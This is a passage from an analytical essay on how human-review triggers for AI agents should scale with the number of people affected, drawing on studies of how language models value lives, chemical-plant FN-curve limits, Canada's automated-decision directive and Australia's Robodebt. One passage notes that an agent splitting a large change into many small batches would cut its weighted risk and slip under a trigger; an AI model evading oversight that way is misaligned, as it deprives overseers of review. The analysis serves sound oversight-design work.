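But the fitted curve isn't a scaling rule. The scaling rule g(N) is a ratio, and ratios of the curve's utilities are meaningless because its zero point is arbitrary. The curve's shape also depends on how erratic the model's choices are. Suppose a model valued lives linearly but made errors that grew in proportion to the numbers. It would tell 1,000 from 2,000 about as reliably as one from two, and a logarithmic curve would fit those choices well too.

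Testing models on gambles could distinguish the two explanations. A model with truly logarithmic values would assign equal utility to saving 10 people for certain and to an even chance of saving one or 100, although the gamble saves 50.5 people on average. Mazeika and colleagues tested gambles and found that the utilities larger models assigned to them were closer to the average utility of the outcomes, but their examples involve money and elections, not different numbers of lives.

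### Objections to the exchange rates

Forcing a model to choose may create a preference. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on two scales. The model favored some countries over others on a four-point scale with no middle option, but chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale.

Mazeika and colleagues partly answer this objection. They found that a model with no preference between two options often picks the same letter when their order is reversed, so averaging over both orders gives an even split. GPT-4o, for example, answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. A forced choice can therefore detect indifference, but it can also magnify a slight preference that would not appear if the model had a neutral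 option. An agent choosing which of two cases gets the last review slot has no neutral option, so the forced result may be the relevant one there. The objection also concerns how models compare nationalities, so it doesn't show that they are indifferent between saving 10 people and saving 100.

Exchange rates also vary with context. The original study found stable utilities across seven languages, changes in punctuation and rewordings of the question. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) instead had five models make their choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The ranking of 50 outcomes stayed broadly the same, but exchange rates shifted by a median factor of 2.47.

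The logarithmic curve explains part of this instability, because it is so flat that a small change in utility corresponds to a large change in the number of people. A shift equal to 13% of the utility gap between saving one person and saving 1,000 multiplies an exchange rate by 2.47. An error of that size is tolerable for a trigger, since it is like miscounting 10,000 customers as 25,000. Choosing the wrong scaling rule can cause an error by a factor of 10,000.

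### Newer models

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the method on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. Within any one religion, nationality or species, utility rose with the number saved almost without exception (the average rank correlation was 0.9998), so these models do not ignore numbers in direct comparisons. The correlation doesn't show how steeply utility rises, because linear, square-root and logarithmic rules all put the numbers in the same order.

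How steeply the researchers' fitted scores rise with the number of people saved also depends on the other options in the comparison. When MiMo V2.5 Pro compared people of different religions, saving 1,000 Muslims scored about 4.3 points higher than saving one. On a logarithmic curve, saving 60 would then score about 2.5 points higher than saving one. When the same model compared humans with other animals, saving 60 humans scored only 0.5 points higher than saving one. The researchers fitted a separate scale to each set of options, so neither figure can be used as the model's general weight for numbers of people.

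In the second half of their study, they tested whether these utilities affect what a model does. They told models that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. Blind judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Work done after a plain instruction to try hard won 76.8% of the time. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a prompt with nothing at stake. These experiments measured writing quality rather than caution, so an agent might still ask for review more often when more people are at risk, but a bank can't infer that from the agent's stated preferences.

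Other updates provide little evidence on how models weigh numbers of people. In *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, Arctotherium used a similar method to compare lives by race and sex, and found only one model, Grok 4 Fast, that was roughly egalitarian on both. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* covers more recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, but it ranks people, companies and countries and doesn't vary the number of lives.

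### Ratings flatten, choices mostly don't

In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models to rate how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. They then fitted a power function of the amount to each set of ratings. An exponent of 1 would mean that the ratings were proportional to the amount. These ratings are self-reports and don't show whether the models feel anything.

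| How the models rated the amounts | Post-trained models | Exponent | Implied rating of £12 relative to £0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each amount in a separate prompt | 9 | 0.01 to 0.37 | 1.04 to 4.5 times |
| One at a time, with earlier ratings in view | 2 | about 0.34 to 0.56 | 4 to 10 times |
| All amounts in one list | 2 | 0.87 to 0.98 | 35 to 55 times |

A proportional rating would be 60 times as high for £12 as for £0.20. At the lowest exponents, any win is rated as feeling about as good as any other. The scale may be part of the reason, because a model that rates £0.20 at 30 would exceed the maximum if it rated £12 in proportion. Many risk scores have the same defect. An agent that scores a mistake affecting one customer as 3 out of 10 can't score the same mistake affecting 10,000 customers in proportion.

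The study's other task had each model choose between a sure amount and a gamble with an even chance of winning or losing larger amounts. Five of the nine models took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it was worth more on average, and at most 10% of the time when it was worth less. When these models rated the same range of amounts, their ratings rose much more slowly as the amounts grew, yet they mostly chose the option worth more on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 70B did so less reliably, taking 83.5% and 73% of the better gambles. GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick hardly distinguished good gambles from bad ones. When the two options were worth the same on average, most models preferred the sure amount.

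Choices between gambles are better evidence about the shape of a curve than choices between certain outcomes, because a gamble forces the model to trade size against probability. An oversight trigger requires the same trade. However, the study tested small sums of money, not people, and models may be more likely to see a maths problem in a bet than in a decision about customers. When the two models in the table's lower rows rated amounts separately, their exponents were roughly 0.2. If those ratings carried over to people, a mistake affecting 10,000 customers would seem only about six times as serious as a mistake affecting one. The curve for the people who allocated money to flood projects was about as flat.

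### Dilemmas that change the wording or the number

Models can also change their answers when the number of people stays the same. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule might prevent harm, such as killing a gang leader to free hostages. One set of variations stated the consequences explicitly, with phrases like "to prevent greater loss of life", without changing the available actions or the number of people involved. Most models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. Newer open models, such as those from Meta and DeepSeek, tended to change their answers more than their predecessors did, while newer closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic changed theirs less.

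Some shift in the answers is reasonable, because the added phrase can clarify something the original left vague. The answers of people in a small survey also shifted, by about 8 points. But the wording shouldn't matter if the facts are the same. At a bank, a shift of this size would let the person describing a borderline change determine, by their choice of words, whether it gets reviewed.

Few tests vary only the number of victims. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It uses nine dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, and varies the ratio of lives saved to lives lost from 1:10 to 10:1 while holding the characters' other features constant. In text, most of the six models responded to the ratio. Llama 3.2 90B chose to act about 10% of the time at the worst ratio and 60% at the best. When the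 dilemmas were presented as pictures containing the text, it acted between 30% and 35% of the time at every ratio. LLaVA, an older research model, went from rarely acting in text to almost always acting with pictures, whatever the ratio.

The models could read the words in the pictures almost perfectly, so misreading doesn't explain the change. An agent that operates a bank's software from screenshots might therefore respond less to "10,000 accounts" on a screen than to the same words in a prompt. The experiment only tested ratios up to ten, so it can't show whether a model distinguishes a thousand people from a million. The six models are also well behind current ones.

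The language of the prompt may also matter. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) varied the size of the payoffs in cooperation games, not the number of people affected, and found that a model's sensitivity to scale depended on the language. English produced the greatest sensitivity in four of five models.

### Using a count instead of a rating

The same agent might therefore let a bulk change through when it scores the change on its own, and stop a harmless one because its description mentions grave consequences. A single correction factor can't fix both errors. It is probably safer to have the agent look up the number of accounts and enter it in a form, and have ordinary software apply the bank's scaling rule. The agent would still have to estimate the chance of a mistake and the loss per customer, but the multiplication would no longer depend on the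 wording.

Telling the agent to think about the stakes seems less promising. *UtilityBench* (2026) tested four models on a set of questions, half of which they should have refused, and all four answered more than 70%. A hint that they could refuse made all of them more cautious. An instruction to assess each question's risk first had inconsistent effects and didn't substantially improve the balance between useful answers and serious errors. A larger model may not help either. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tested shopping choices and found that Gemma 27B was about three times as sensitive to context as the much smaller Gemma 4B, although in the Qwen family the larger models were less sensitive than the smaller ones.

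An experiment could measure an agent's scaling rule. Each prompt would describe a change to payment limits and state the number of accounts affected (N), the chance of a mistake, the loss per customer, the cost of a review and the share of mistakes that reviewers catch. The agent would either make the change or ask for a review. For each N from one to a million, the researchers would lower the chance of a mistake until the agent asked for a review in only half of the runs. Dividing this threshold at N = 1 by the threshold at a larger N gives g(N). If the threshold fell from 0.02 for one account to 0.002 for 10,000, the agent would be weighing 10,000 people as about 10, close to the logarithmic rule. A fall to 0.0002 would match the square-root rule.

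The researchers would repeat the test with several changes in one list, with the request as a screenshot, and with an added sentence about a customer whose rent payment bounced. None of these should move the switching point. In another condition, the agent would only fill in the form and software would decide. Some prompts should leave out the number of accounts so the agent has to query the database, because the formula doesn't help if the agent enters the wrong count.

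A model may recognise this as a textbook problem and multiply correctly, as most did with the small bets. A second version should therefore hide the arithmetic. The agent would read real code changes, some with planted faults, in copies that differ only in the number of accounts affected. If it multiplied correctly in the first version but asked for review equally often in the second, however many accounts were affected, the bank would have good reason to use the form.

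## Dutch and British limits on accidents that kill many people

Dutch and British regulators of chemical plants set numerical rules for how much rarer an accident must be as the number of people it could kill rises. Dutch policy required an accident that could kill 100 people to be 100 times rarer than one that could kill 10, which corresponds to the superlinear rule g(N) = N². British guidance set the figure at ten times rarer, which is the linear rule.

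### The Dutch line

Both countries use a graph called an FN-curve. For each number N, it shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. Engineers list a plant's possible accidents, estimate how often each would happen and how many people it would kill, and add up the frequencies of all those with at least N deaths. A limit line then gives the highest tolerable F for each N:

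F ≤ C / N^α.

C is the limit for accidents that kill at least one person. The exponent α (alpha) determines how quickly the limit falls as the number of deaths rises. TU Delft calls a line with α = 1 risk neutral and one with α = 2 risk averse. The Dutch line for hazardous plants has C = 0.001 and α = 2. The table compares it with the British line and with a risk-neutral line that has the same C.

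| Deaths (N or more) | Dutch line, 0.001 / N² | Same C with α = 1 | British line, 0.01 / N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | once in 1,000 years | once in 1,000 years | once in 100 years |
| 10 | once in 100,000 years | once in 10,000 years | once in 1,000 years |
| 50 | once in 2.5 million years | once in 50,000 years | once in 5,000 years |
| 100 | once in 10 million years | once in 100,000 years | once in 10,000 years |
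| 1,000 | once in a billion years | once in a million years | once in 100,000 years |

Suppose a plant is expected to have a fire that kills 10 people once every 200,000 years and an explosion that kills 100 people once every 5 million years. The fire causes more deaths on average, 0.00005 a year compared with 0.00002. But the plant meets the Dutch limit for 10 deaths and exceeds the limit for 100, because the explosion is twice as frequent as that limit allows. With α = 1, the plant would meet both limits.

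Why a square? One derivation comes from a Dutch advisory committee on flood defences, which proposed a cap on deaths across the whole country. The expected number of deaths a year, plus three standard deviations, should not exceed 100 × β, where β is a policy factor that is smaller for risks people don't choose. The standard deviation measures how much the yearly toll varies. For plants, the argument runs as follows:

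1. If a plant has a small yearly chance p of an accident that kills N people, the standard deviation of its yearly deaths is about N × √p.
2. For 1,000 independent plants, it is about N × √(1,000p).
3. When accidents are rare and large, the expected number of deaths is small compared with three standard deviations, so it can be left out.
4. With β = 0.03, the cap is three deaths, so 3 × N × √(1,000p) must not exceed 3.
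5. Therefore p must not exceed 0.001 / N², which is the Dutch line.

In this derivation, the exponent is 2 because the committee penalised variation in the yearly death toll. The derivation doesn't need to assume that a death matters more when other people die in the same accident. The match also depends on the choice of β. The committee's approach gives β = 0.01 for factories, which would make the limit nine times stricter.

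Dutch authorities treated the line as a reference value and had to give reasons for accepting a plant, whether it fell above or below the line. The line predates the Environment and Planning Act, which took effect in 2024, so it is safer to read it as earlier Dutch policy than as the current rule.

### The British criterion

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), a policy statement from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets its limit at a single point instead of along a line. It proposes that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if the estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. The figure is based on ministers' earlier judgment that the risk from industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames was just tolerable after improvements. HSE calls its criteria guidelines and warns that they apply directly only to major industrial installations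 and may not suit risks such as burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums.

HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a later circular for inspectors of major hazard sites, extends the point into a line with α = 1. At 50 deaths, the Dutch limit is 500 times stricter than this line, but the two systems differ by less than that because the British line marks the top of a middle zone in which a company must still reduce the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. The bottom of the zone is about 100 times lower than the top.

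The agency did experiment with a superlinear rule, a quick screening measure called the risk integral. It weighted each accident by the number of deaths raised to the power 1.4, so one accident killing 100 people counted as much as 631 separate deaths. According to the circular, later research cast doubt on this kind of weighting, and inspectors should rely on the expected number of deaths instead.

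*Recent Developments in the Use of Societal Risk Assessment for Land Use*, an HSE paper (O'Donnell, 2009), estimates that about 50 of Britain's 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded the criterion. Under the circular, inspectors did not force companies to reduce a risk that was high only because of the number of people exposed. They encouraged cheap improvements and hoped for larger ones when companies replaced old equipment. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018) notes that the criteria are not law, although industry has widely accepted them for years.

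HSE had marked the circular as withdrawn by January 2026. The 2001 document is now in the National Archives, but HSE said in June 2025 that it was turning the document's framework into web pages and did not intend to change the principles. Neilson and Nicholls's *Understanding Major Hazard Human Harm Risk Assessment (MHHHRA) for COMAH* describes an industry guideline, planned for the first half of 2026, that would still have companies draw an FN-curve for each site and compare it with HSE's criteria.

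### Reasons for a steeper line

There is only poor evidence for the usual argument for α = 2, which is that the public minds one accident that kills 1,000 people more than 1,000 accidents that kill one person each. O'Donnell cites a literature review that found little sign of aversion to multiple deaths as such. People reacted more strongly to accidents that inspired dread, that suggested further danger or that they could blame on a company or the government. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, also found more evidence against a general aversion to catastrophes than for it. Both reviews are consistent with the experiments on birds and flood projects, in which people's reactions grew much more slowly than the number of victims.

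An accident that suggests further danger deserves a strong response. If an explosion exposes a design fault that 20 other plants share, more people are at risk than anyone had realised. But an accident that kills one person can expose the same fault, so the number of victims is a crude guide to how much further danger an accident reveals.

Disasters also damage institutions. UKOPA (2025), an association of British pipeline operators, reproduces an earlier HSE circular that gives the Ladbroke Grove rail crash as an example. The crash, which killed about 30 people in London in 1999, led to a public inquiry, raised doubts about both the rail industry and its regulator, and had major effects on HSE's costs and staffing. HSE wanted officials to consider such effects when writing the rules, but did not want each company to include them when deciding whether its own site was safe enough.

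An exponent is a clumsy way to represent an accident's indirect damage. *F-N Criterion lines*, a set of slides by Høj, an engineer at a consultancy, works out what an exponent of α = 2 implies if preventing one death is worth 7 million Swiss francs. An accident that kills 100 people would have to cause about 69 billion francs of harm beyond the deaths, and one that kills 1,000 would have to cause about 7 trillion. Høj recommends estimating the indirect damage directly.

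Insurance provides a better argument. In *How safe is safe enough?*, a doctoral thesis on Dutch safety policy, Jongejan (2008) points out that ordinary cost-benefit analysis assumes people can insure fully against a loss at a fair price. When they can't, carrying the risk costs them more than the average loss. Very large floods are hard to insure because so many people claim at once. Likewise, a company that could easily compensate 100 victims might go bankrupt before compensating 100,000, and the later victims would then lose more than the earlier ones.

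Uncertainty about the worst cases is also a reason for a steeper line. According to HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, another withdrawn circular, estimates of accident frequency can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If the true frequency is equally likely to be ten times the estimate or a tenth of it, the average is about five times the estimate. If the possible error for the largest accidents is a factor of 100, the average is about 50 times the estimate. Even a regulator who gave every death the same weight would then want the limit on estimated frequency to fall faster than 1/N. However, this correction should be made to the probability of harm, and it shrinks as the estimates improve.

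### Reasons against it

Someone who dies in an explosion that kills 100 people loses as much as someone who dies alone in an accident. Yet under α = 2, the explosion counts as much as 10,000 separate deaths. A regulator who took this literally would let 9,000 people die in separate accidents to prevent one accident that kills 100. Even someone who thinks disasters are especially bad might find that hard to justify to the families of the 9,000.

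Superlinear rules also reward people for splitting up projects, which O'Donnell calls "salami slicing". Suppose a builder wants to put up houses near a plant, where one accident could kill 100 of the new residents. Under N², the development has a weight of 10,000. If the builder submits ten applications with 10 possible deaths each, and the planners assess them separately, the weights add up to only 1,000. An AI agent that split a change to a million accounts into 1,000 equal batches would likewise cut its total weight to a thousandth.

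Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, make a different objection, which applies to limit lines of any steepness. A line tests a plant only at the point where its curve comes closest to the limit, and ignores the rest of the curve. They argue that this can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent decisions. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, illustrate the inconsistency with a deliberately lax limit of F ≤ 1/N:

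1. One plant has an accident that kills 10 people every 10 years on average. Another has an accident that kills 100 people every 100 years. Each is exactly at the limit.
2. If a regulator assesses the two as one system, the limit should double to 2/N.
3. The combined frequency of accidents that kill 10 or more is 0.11 a year, against a limit of 0.2. For 100 or more, it is 0.01 against 0.02.
4. The pair therefore reaches at most 55% of its limit, although each plant is only just tolerable by itself.

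If the regulator didn't double the limit, the pair would fail, because 0.11 is above 0.1. This could easily happen in practice, because HSE's 2001 criterion treats all the chemical units that one company controls at one location as a single activity. Whether a site passes could therefore depend on who owns it.

Høj shows that plants can meet the same limit line but differ greatly in total risk. Under F ≤ 0.01/N, which is also the British line, a plant with only one possible accident, exactly at the limit, causes an average of 0.01 deaths a year. A plant whose curve touches the line at every N up to 1,000 causes about 0.075, but both are equally acceptable under this limit.

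The British tests could contradict each other. The circular on major hazard sites sets its upper boundary for expected deaths at 75,000, which matches Høj's figure of 0.075 a year if the unit is deaths per million years. A plant whose only possible accident would kill 50 people once in 1,000 years would exceed the 2001 criterion fivefold, but its expected deaths would be 0.05 a year, which is below the circular's boundary.

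Evans and Verlander would replace the line with a rule that minimises the average harm from accidents. This removes the inconsistency, because the average harm from two plants is the sum of their separate averages. The rule leaves open how to measure harm, so a regulator could give each accident a weight of N² before taking the average. A supporter of α = 2 could therefore accept their criticism of lines and keep the aversion to disasters. Some forms of aversion don't fit this approach. In *Estimating Farmer's risk aversion*, Momal (2014) argues that the version the engineer Farmer introduced in the early days of nuclear safety goes beyond expected utility theory, the standard framework for averaging over outcomes.

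HSE defends limits by arguing that cost-benefit analysis would permit any risk if the benefits were large enough. It believes that society finds some consequences too extreme to accept, however unlikely they are. The agency admits that FN-curves have drawbacks and calls them helpful "in the absence of much else". Its argument is a fair reason to have an upper limit, but it doesn't support any particular exponent.

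### Why Dutch floods got a different rule

Jongejan found that Dutch limits for chemical plants gave extra weight to large death tolls. The cost-benefit analyses for flood defences valued deaths linearly, even though a large flood could kill far more people than most chemical accidents.

Jongejan treats a chemical plant as a business that imposes a danger on its neighbours, and a dyke as a public good that protects everyone behind it. This difference could justify a stricter limit for plants at every N, which means a smaller C, but it doesn't explain why the hundredth death should count for more in an explosion than in a flood. Jongejan thinks limits should vary with the cost of reducing the risk.

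The advisory committee's method for Dutch flood policy sets limits on each person's own risk, large death tolls and economic cost, and applies the strictest. In TU Delft's example, a flood kills a tenth of the people exposed to it. The limit on individual risk then allows one flood in 10,000 years, however many people live behind the dyke. The limit on large death tolls allows 0.11/N² floods a year, where N is the number of deaths, so it tightens with the square of the death toll and becomes the stricter of the two above about 33 deaths. TU Delft reports that the principles of this method went into the proposals for new Dutch flood standards, which have been in place since 2017.

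### Limits and triggers for an AI agent

A limit line caps how often an activity may go wrong, while an oversight trigger determines when a human should review an action. An AI agent can satisfy the trigger and still exceed the limit. Suppose a bank decides that wrong changes affecting 10,000 or more customers may happen at most once in 10 years. Its agent makes 1,000 changes of that size a year, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, so it makes about one such mistake a year. If humans review every change and catch half of the mistakes, one still gets through about every two years, five times as often as the limit allows. Under the trigger, the agent could continue after each review. To meet the limit, the bank would also have to make the agent more reliable, add further checks or stop it from making changes that large.

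The limit also accounts for how often the agent acts. If the agent makes twice as many changes, each must be half as likely to be wrong. The review rule doesn't account for frequency, because it applies to one action at a time. Stanley and colleagues write that a typical plant site might have ten accident scenarios of similar size, so engineers often give each one a tenth of the site's limit. A bank could likewise divide its overall limit among changes to payment limits, account freezes and other types of change.

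Britain's three zones could also be adapted. The agent could not take actions in the top zone, would need approval in the middle zone and could act alone in the bottom one. HSE's circular on ALARP decisions required companies to adopt a safety measure near the bottom of the middle zone if it cost no more than its benefit, or perhaps twice its benefit, and one near the top if it cost up to at least ten times its benefit. Applying a factor of ten to the review rule would cut p* to a tenth. As N and the total risk grew, the trigger would become somewhat steeper than linear, but far less steep than N².

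AI oversight rules shouldn't use the same values of C and α. Those values concern deaths, and the British figure rests on what ministers accepted at one industrial site. Chemical engineers also have records of how often valves and tanks fail, whereas a company may replace the model behind its agent several times a year, which leaves little time to collect similar records. For large changes, using N² instead of a linear rule would make little practical difference, because even the linear rule would mean "always ask".

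A bank could justify N² without any special aversion to disasters in one situation. Suppose its staff can correct 5,000 accounts a day, and each customer's loss is proportional to how long they wait. Customers wait one day on average if a mistake affects 10,000 of them, and 100 days if it affects a million. The total waiting time rises from 10,000 customer-days to 100 million, so 100 times as many customers suffer 10,000 times as much harm in total.

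## Canada's rule for automated decisions and Australia's Robodebt

Canada's federal government sets how much human involvement an automated decision needs mainly by how badly the decision could affect someone, and the number of people affected hardly matters. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019, covers systems that make or help make decisions about people's rights, privileges or interests, such as who gets a benefit. Before using such a system, a department must fill in a questionnaire and publish the results. The score puts the system at one of four levels.

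| Level | Share of maximum score | Likely effects of a decision | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, reversible and brief | The system may decide alone |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | The system may decide alone |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse and ongoing | A human makes the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | A human makes the final decision |

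The human roles in this table come from the directive's 2023 text. The Secretariat's draft amendments, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the rule for Levels III and IV and added that humans should help check quality at the lower levels. May 2026 guidance in the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* still describes human involvement as increasing with the level.

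### What the questionnaire scores

The questionnaire has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. Questions about data are worth up to 55 points and questions about impact up to 52. The remaining points are for questions about the project (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8).

Level III starts at about 86 points. A system with the highest possible score for both impact and type of decision would have only 60 points from those two areas, or 36% of the maximum, which puts it in Level II. So even a system that could cause grave and permanent harm is allowed to make decisions without human involvement, unless it scores about 26 more points for factors such as using personal information or being hard to explain.

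Safeguards can lower the level too. Another 41 questions, worth 77 points, cover measures such as audit trails and consultation. Earning at least 80% of those points cuts a department's risk score by 15%. A system with 95 risk points would then drop from 56% to 48%, and the department would no longer need a human to make the final decision. The reduction makes sense if the safeguards make mistakes rarer or easier to correct, but departments earn some of the points by publishing documents, which may do neither.

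The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) contains no question about how many people the system will affect. One question covers major effects on staff, including staff numbers. Another asks what proportion of clients the system will apply to, with answers ranging from "0 to 25%" to "100%". A system that handles all 400 applicants to a small grant programme belongs in the top band, while one that handles a fifth of five million benefit claims belongs in the bottom band, although it affects a million people. The students who preferred to save lives in the smaller refugee camp similarly used a share in place of a number.

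The 2026 guidance suggests that departments review their answers more often when a system affects many clients or handles a high volume of cases. These reviews cover the whole system and don't change who makes each decision.

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, based on an older version of the questionnaire, show how the rule applies to a large system. New pay records can require the department to recalculate a person's unemployment benefit. About 300,000 such cases arise each year, and the pandemic brought more than 1.7 million. A machine-learning model predicts which recalculations of old claims would change nothing, so that the department can close those cases.

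The system scored 30 points, which put it at Level I. Eighteen of those points came from questions about data. The system would have scored the same with 300 cases a year as with 300,000, because no scored question measured volume. The department says that the model correctly identifies claims with no change 90% of the time, and that the worst outcome is that someone misses an increase they were due. If one closed case in 100 involved an underpayment, closing 200,000 cases would leave 2,000 people underpaid. The department does check random closed cases and recalculates a claim when the client asks about it, though Level I requires neither.

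### Two European rules for two kinds of review

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by a machine if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. *France* (2025), a guide by the law firm Rödl & Partner, describes such decisions as prohibited by default, with exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand that a human review the decision. Article 22 gives each loan applicant the same right whether an automated system refuses one person or a million.

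Article 35 concerns the system as a whole. A company must assess the risks before starting any processing likely to put people's rights at high risk. Two of the article's three examples depend on scale: large-scale use of sensitive data, such as health records, and large-scale monitoring of public places. The law sets no numerical threshold for "large-scale." European data protection authorities advised in 2017 that companies should consider the number of people affected, as a figure or as a share of the relevant population.

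Under the two articles, the rule for an individual decision is the same however many people are affected, while the rule for the design takes that number into account. The details may change, because the European Commission's *règlement omnibus numérique* (2025) proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025.

The EU's AI Act goes further for remote biometric identification systems, such as a camera that compares faces in a crowd with a watch list. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a match from such a system until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Laws on policing, migration, border control and asylum can waive this check as disproportionate. More generally, Article 14 requires high-risk systems to allow human oversight that suits the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Amendments adopted in June 2026 set new starting dates for the duties on high-risk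 systems (Shumaker, *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

The two-person check is also the same at any scale, because each match needs two people whether the system produces one a year or 1,000 a day. Its value depends on whether the two people make different mistakes. If each catches half of the false matches, and one person's misses are unrelated to the other's, together they catch 75%. If the same blurred photograph misleads both, the second person doesn't catch the first one's error.

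### How Robodebt worked

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover welfare overpayments. It used a simple automated rule, with no machine learning, and the rule was wrong for a great many people. A public inquiry reported on the scheme in July 2023 (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023). *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, a legal blog post (barnoldlaw, 2023), quotes the inquiry's description of the scheme as "neither fair nor legal".

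A person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave earnings over much longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme filled the gap by income averaging:

1. Software compared a person's income in the tax records with the income they had reported while receiving benefits.
2. If the two didn't match, the agency told the person to explain the difference, which could mean finding payslips from years earlier.
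3. If the person didn't provide enough evidence, the software divided the income in the tax records evenly between fortnights.
4. Where this average was higher than the income the person had reported, the software treated the difference as undeclared and calculated a debt.

Suppose a student earns nothing for 13 fortnights while receiving a benefit, then leaves the benefit and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. The year's income is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$400, the software would calculate that each of the 13 benefit payments was A$300 too high and issue a demand for A$3,900, although the student reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

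Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. An article in The Conversation points out that many people on benefits don't have steady full-time work, and that students are especially exposed because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. A parliamentary committee heard from a youth worker on rotating day, afternoon and night shifts who had found it impossible to report earnings accurately (findings reproduced in barnoldlaw, 2022).

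Before the scheme, officers manually reviewed about 20,000 mismatches a year and could make enquiries before deciding that someone owed money. Averaging reduced this investigation, as Austaxpolicy explains, and people now had to prove they didn't owe the debt. The agency ran pilots in 2015 and began the full online version in September 2016. By late 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, a journal for lawyers, which is a rate of over a million a year.

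Robodebt wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, The New Daily (2023) reports. That is about A$2,000 each, but the average doesn't reflect the worst cases. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes evidence from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

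In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone, according to a summary by the regulator APRA, *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). In 2020 it settled a class action for A$112 million in compensation, plus refunds and cancelled debts. It agreed to pay another A$475 million in 2025, and a court approved that second settlement in June 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, over three times the amount wrongly recovered. About 125,000 people will share the compensation, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. In August 2026 the company that had funded the case was still appealing over its own payout, according to Caulfield's *Robodebt class action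 funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026).

### When one mistake repeats

Twenty thousand officers working separately would also have made mistakes, but different ones. Robodebt's mistakes were correlated because they came from one rule, so the number of wrong decisions could stray further from its average.

Suppose an agency makes N decisions, each with a chance p of being wrong, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the errors in any two of them. The average number of wrong decisions is N × p, whatever ρ is. The standard deviation is

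√(N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)).

For 100,000 decisions with a 1% chance of error, this gives:

| Correlation between errors | Average number wrong | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1,000 | 31 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 995 |
| 1 (all right or all wrong) | 1,000 | 9,950 |

If errors are independent, the agency can be confident that close to 1% of its decisions are wrong. It has still wronged about 1,000 people, and correct decisions for other people don't make up for that, but it can predict how many appeals it will get and how much money to set aside for compensation. If the correlation between errors is only 0.01, the standard deviation of the number of errors is already about as large as the average. If errors are perfectly correlated, the agency has a 99% chance of making no errors and a 1% chance of making 100,000.

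A linear rule gives the same stakes in every row, but a review can help more people when errors are correlated. If an officer finds a shared error in an early case, the agency can correct the decision rule before it reaches everyone else, whereas finding an independent error helps one person.

### Reviewing the first few cases

In this example, a bank's agent will change 100,000 accounts one at a time. As before, a mistake costs each affected customer 100, a review costs 1, and the reviewer catches half of all mistakes. Each change has a 1% chance of being wrong.

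If the errors are independent, reviewing the changes costs more than it saves, as in the earlier example of 10,000 separate changes. If one fault would spoil every change, the first review saves 50,000 on average, because it has an even chance of exposing a fault that would otherwise cause an expected loss of 100,000. Each further review halves the expected loss that remains. After n reviews, the bank's expected cost is roughly

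n + N × 0.01 × 100 × 0.5ⁿ.

This cost is lowest at nine reviews for 1,000 accounts, 16 for 100,000 and 19 for a million. Each time N doubles, the bank needs about one more review. So even someone who accepts the linear rule for stakes can reasonably let the number of reviews grow only with the logarithm of N.

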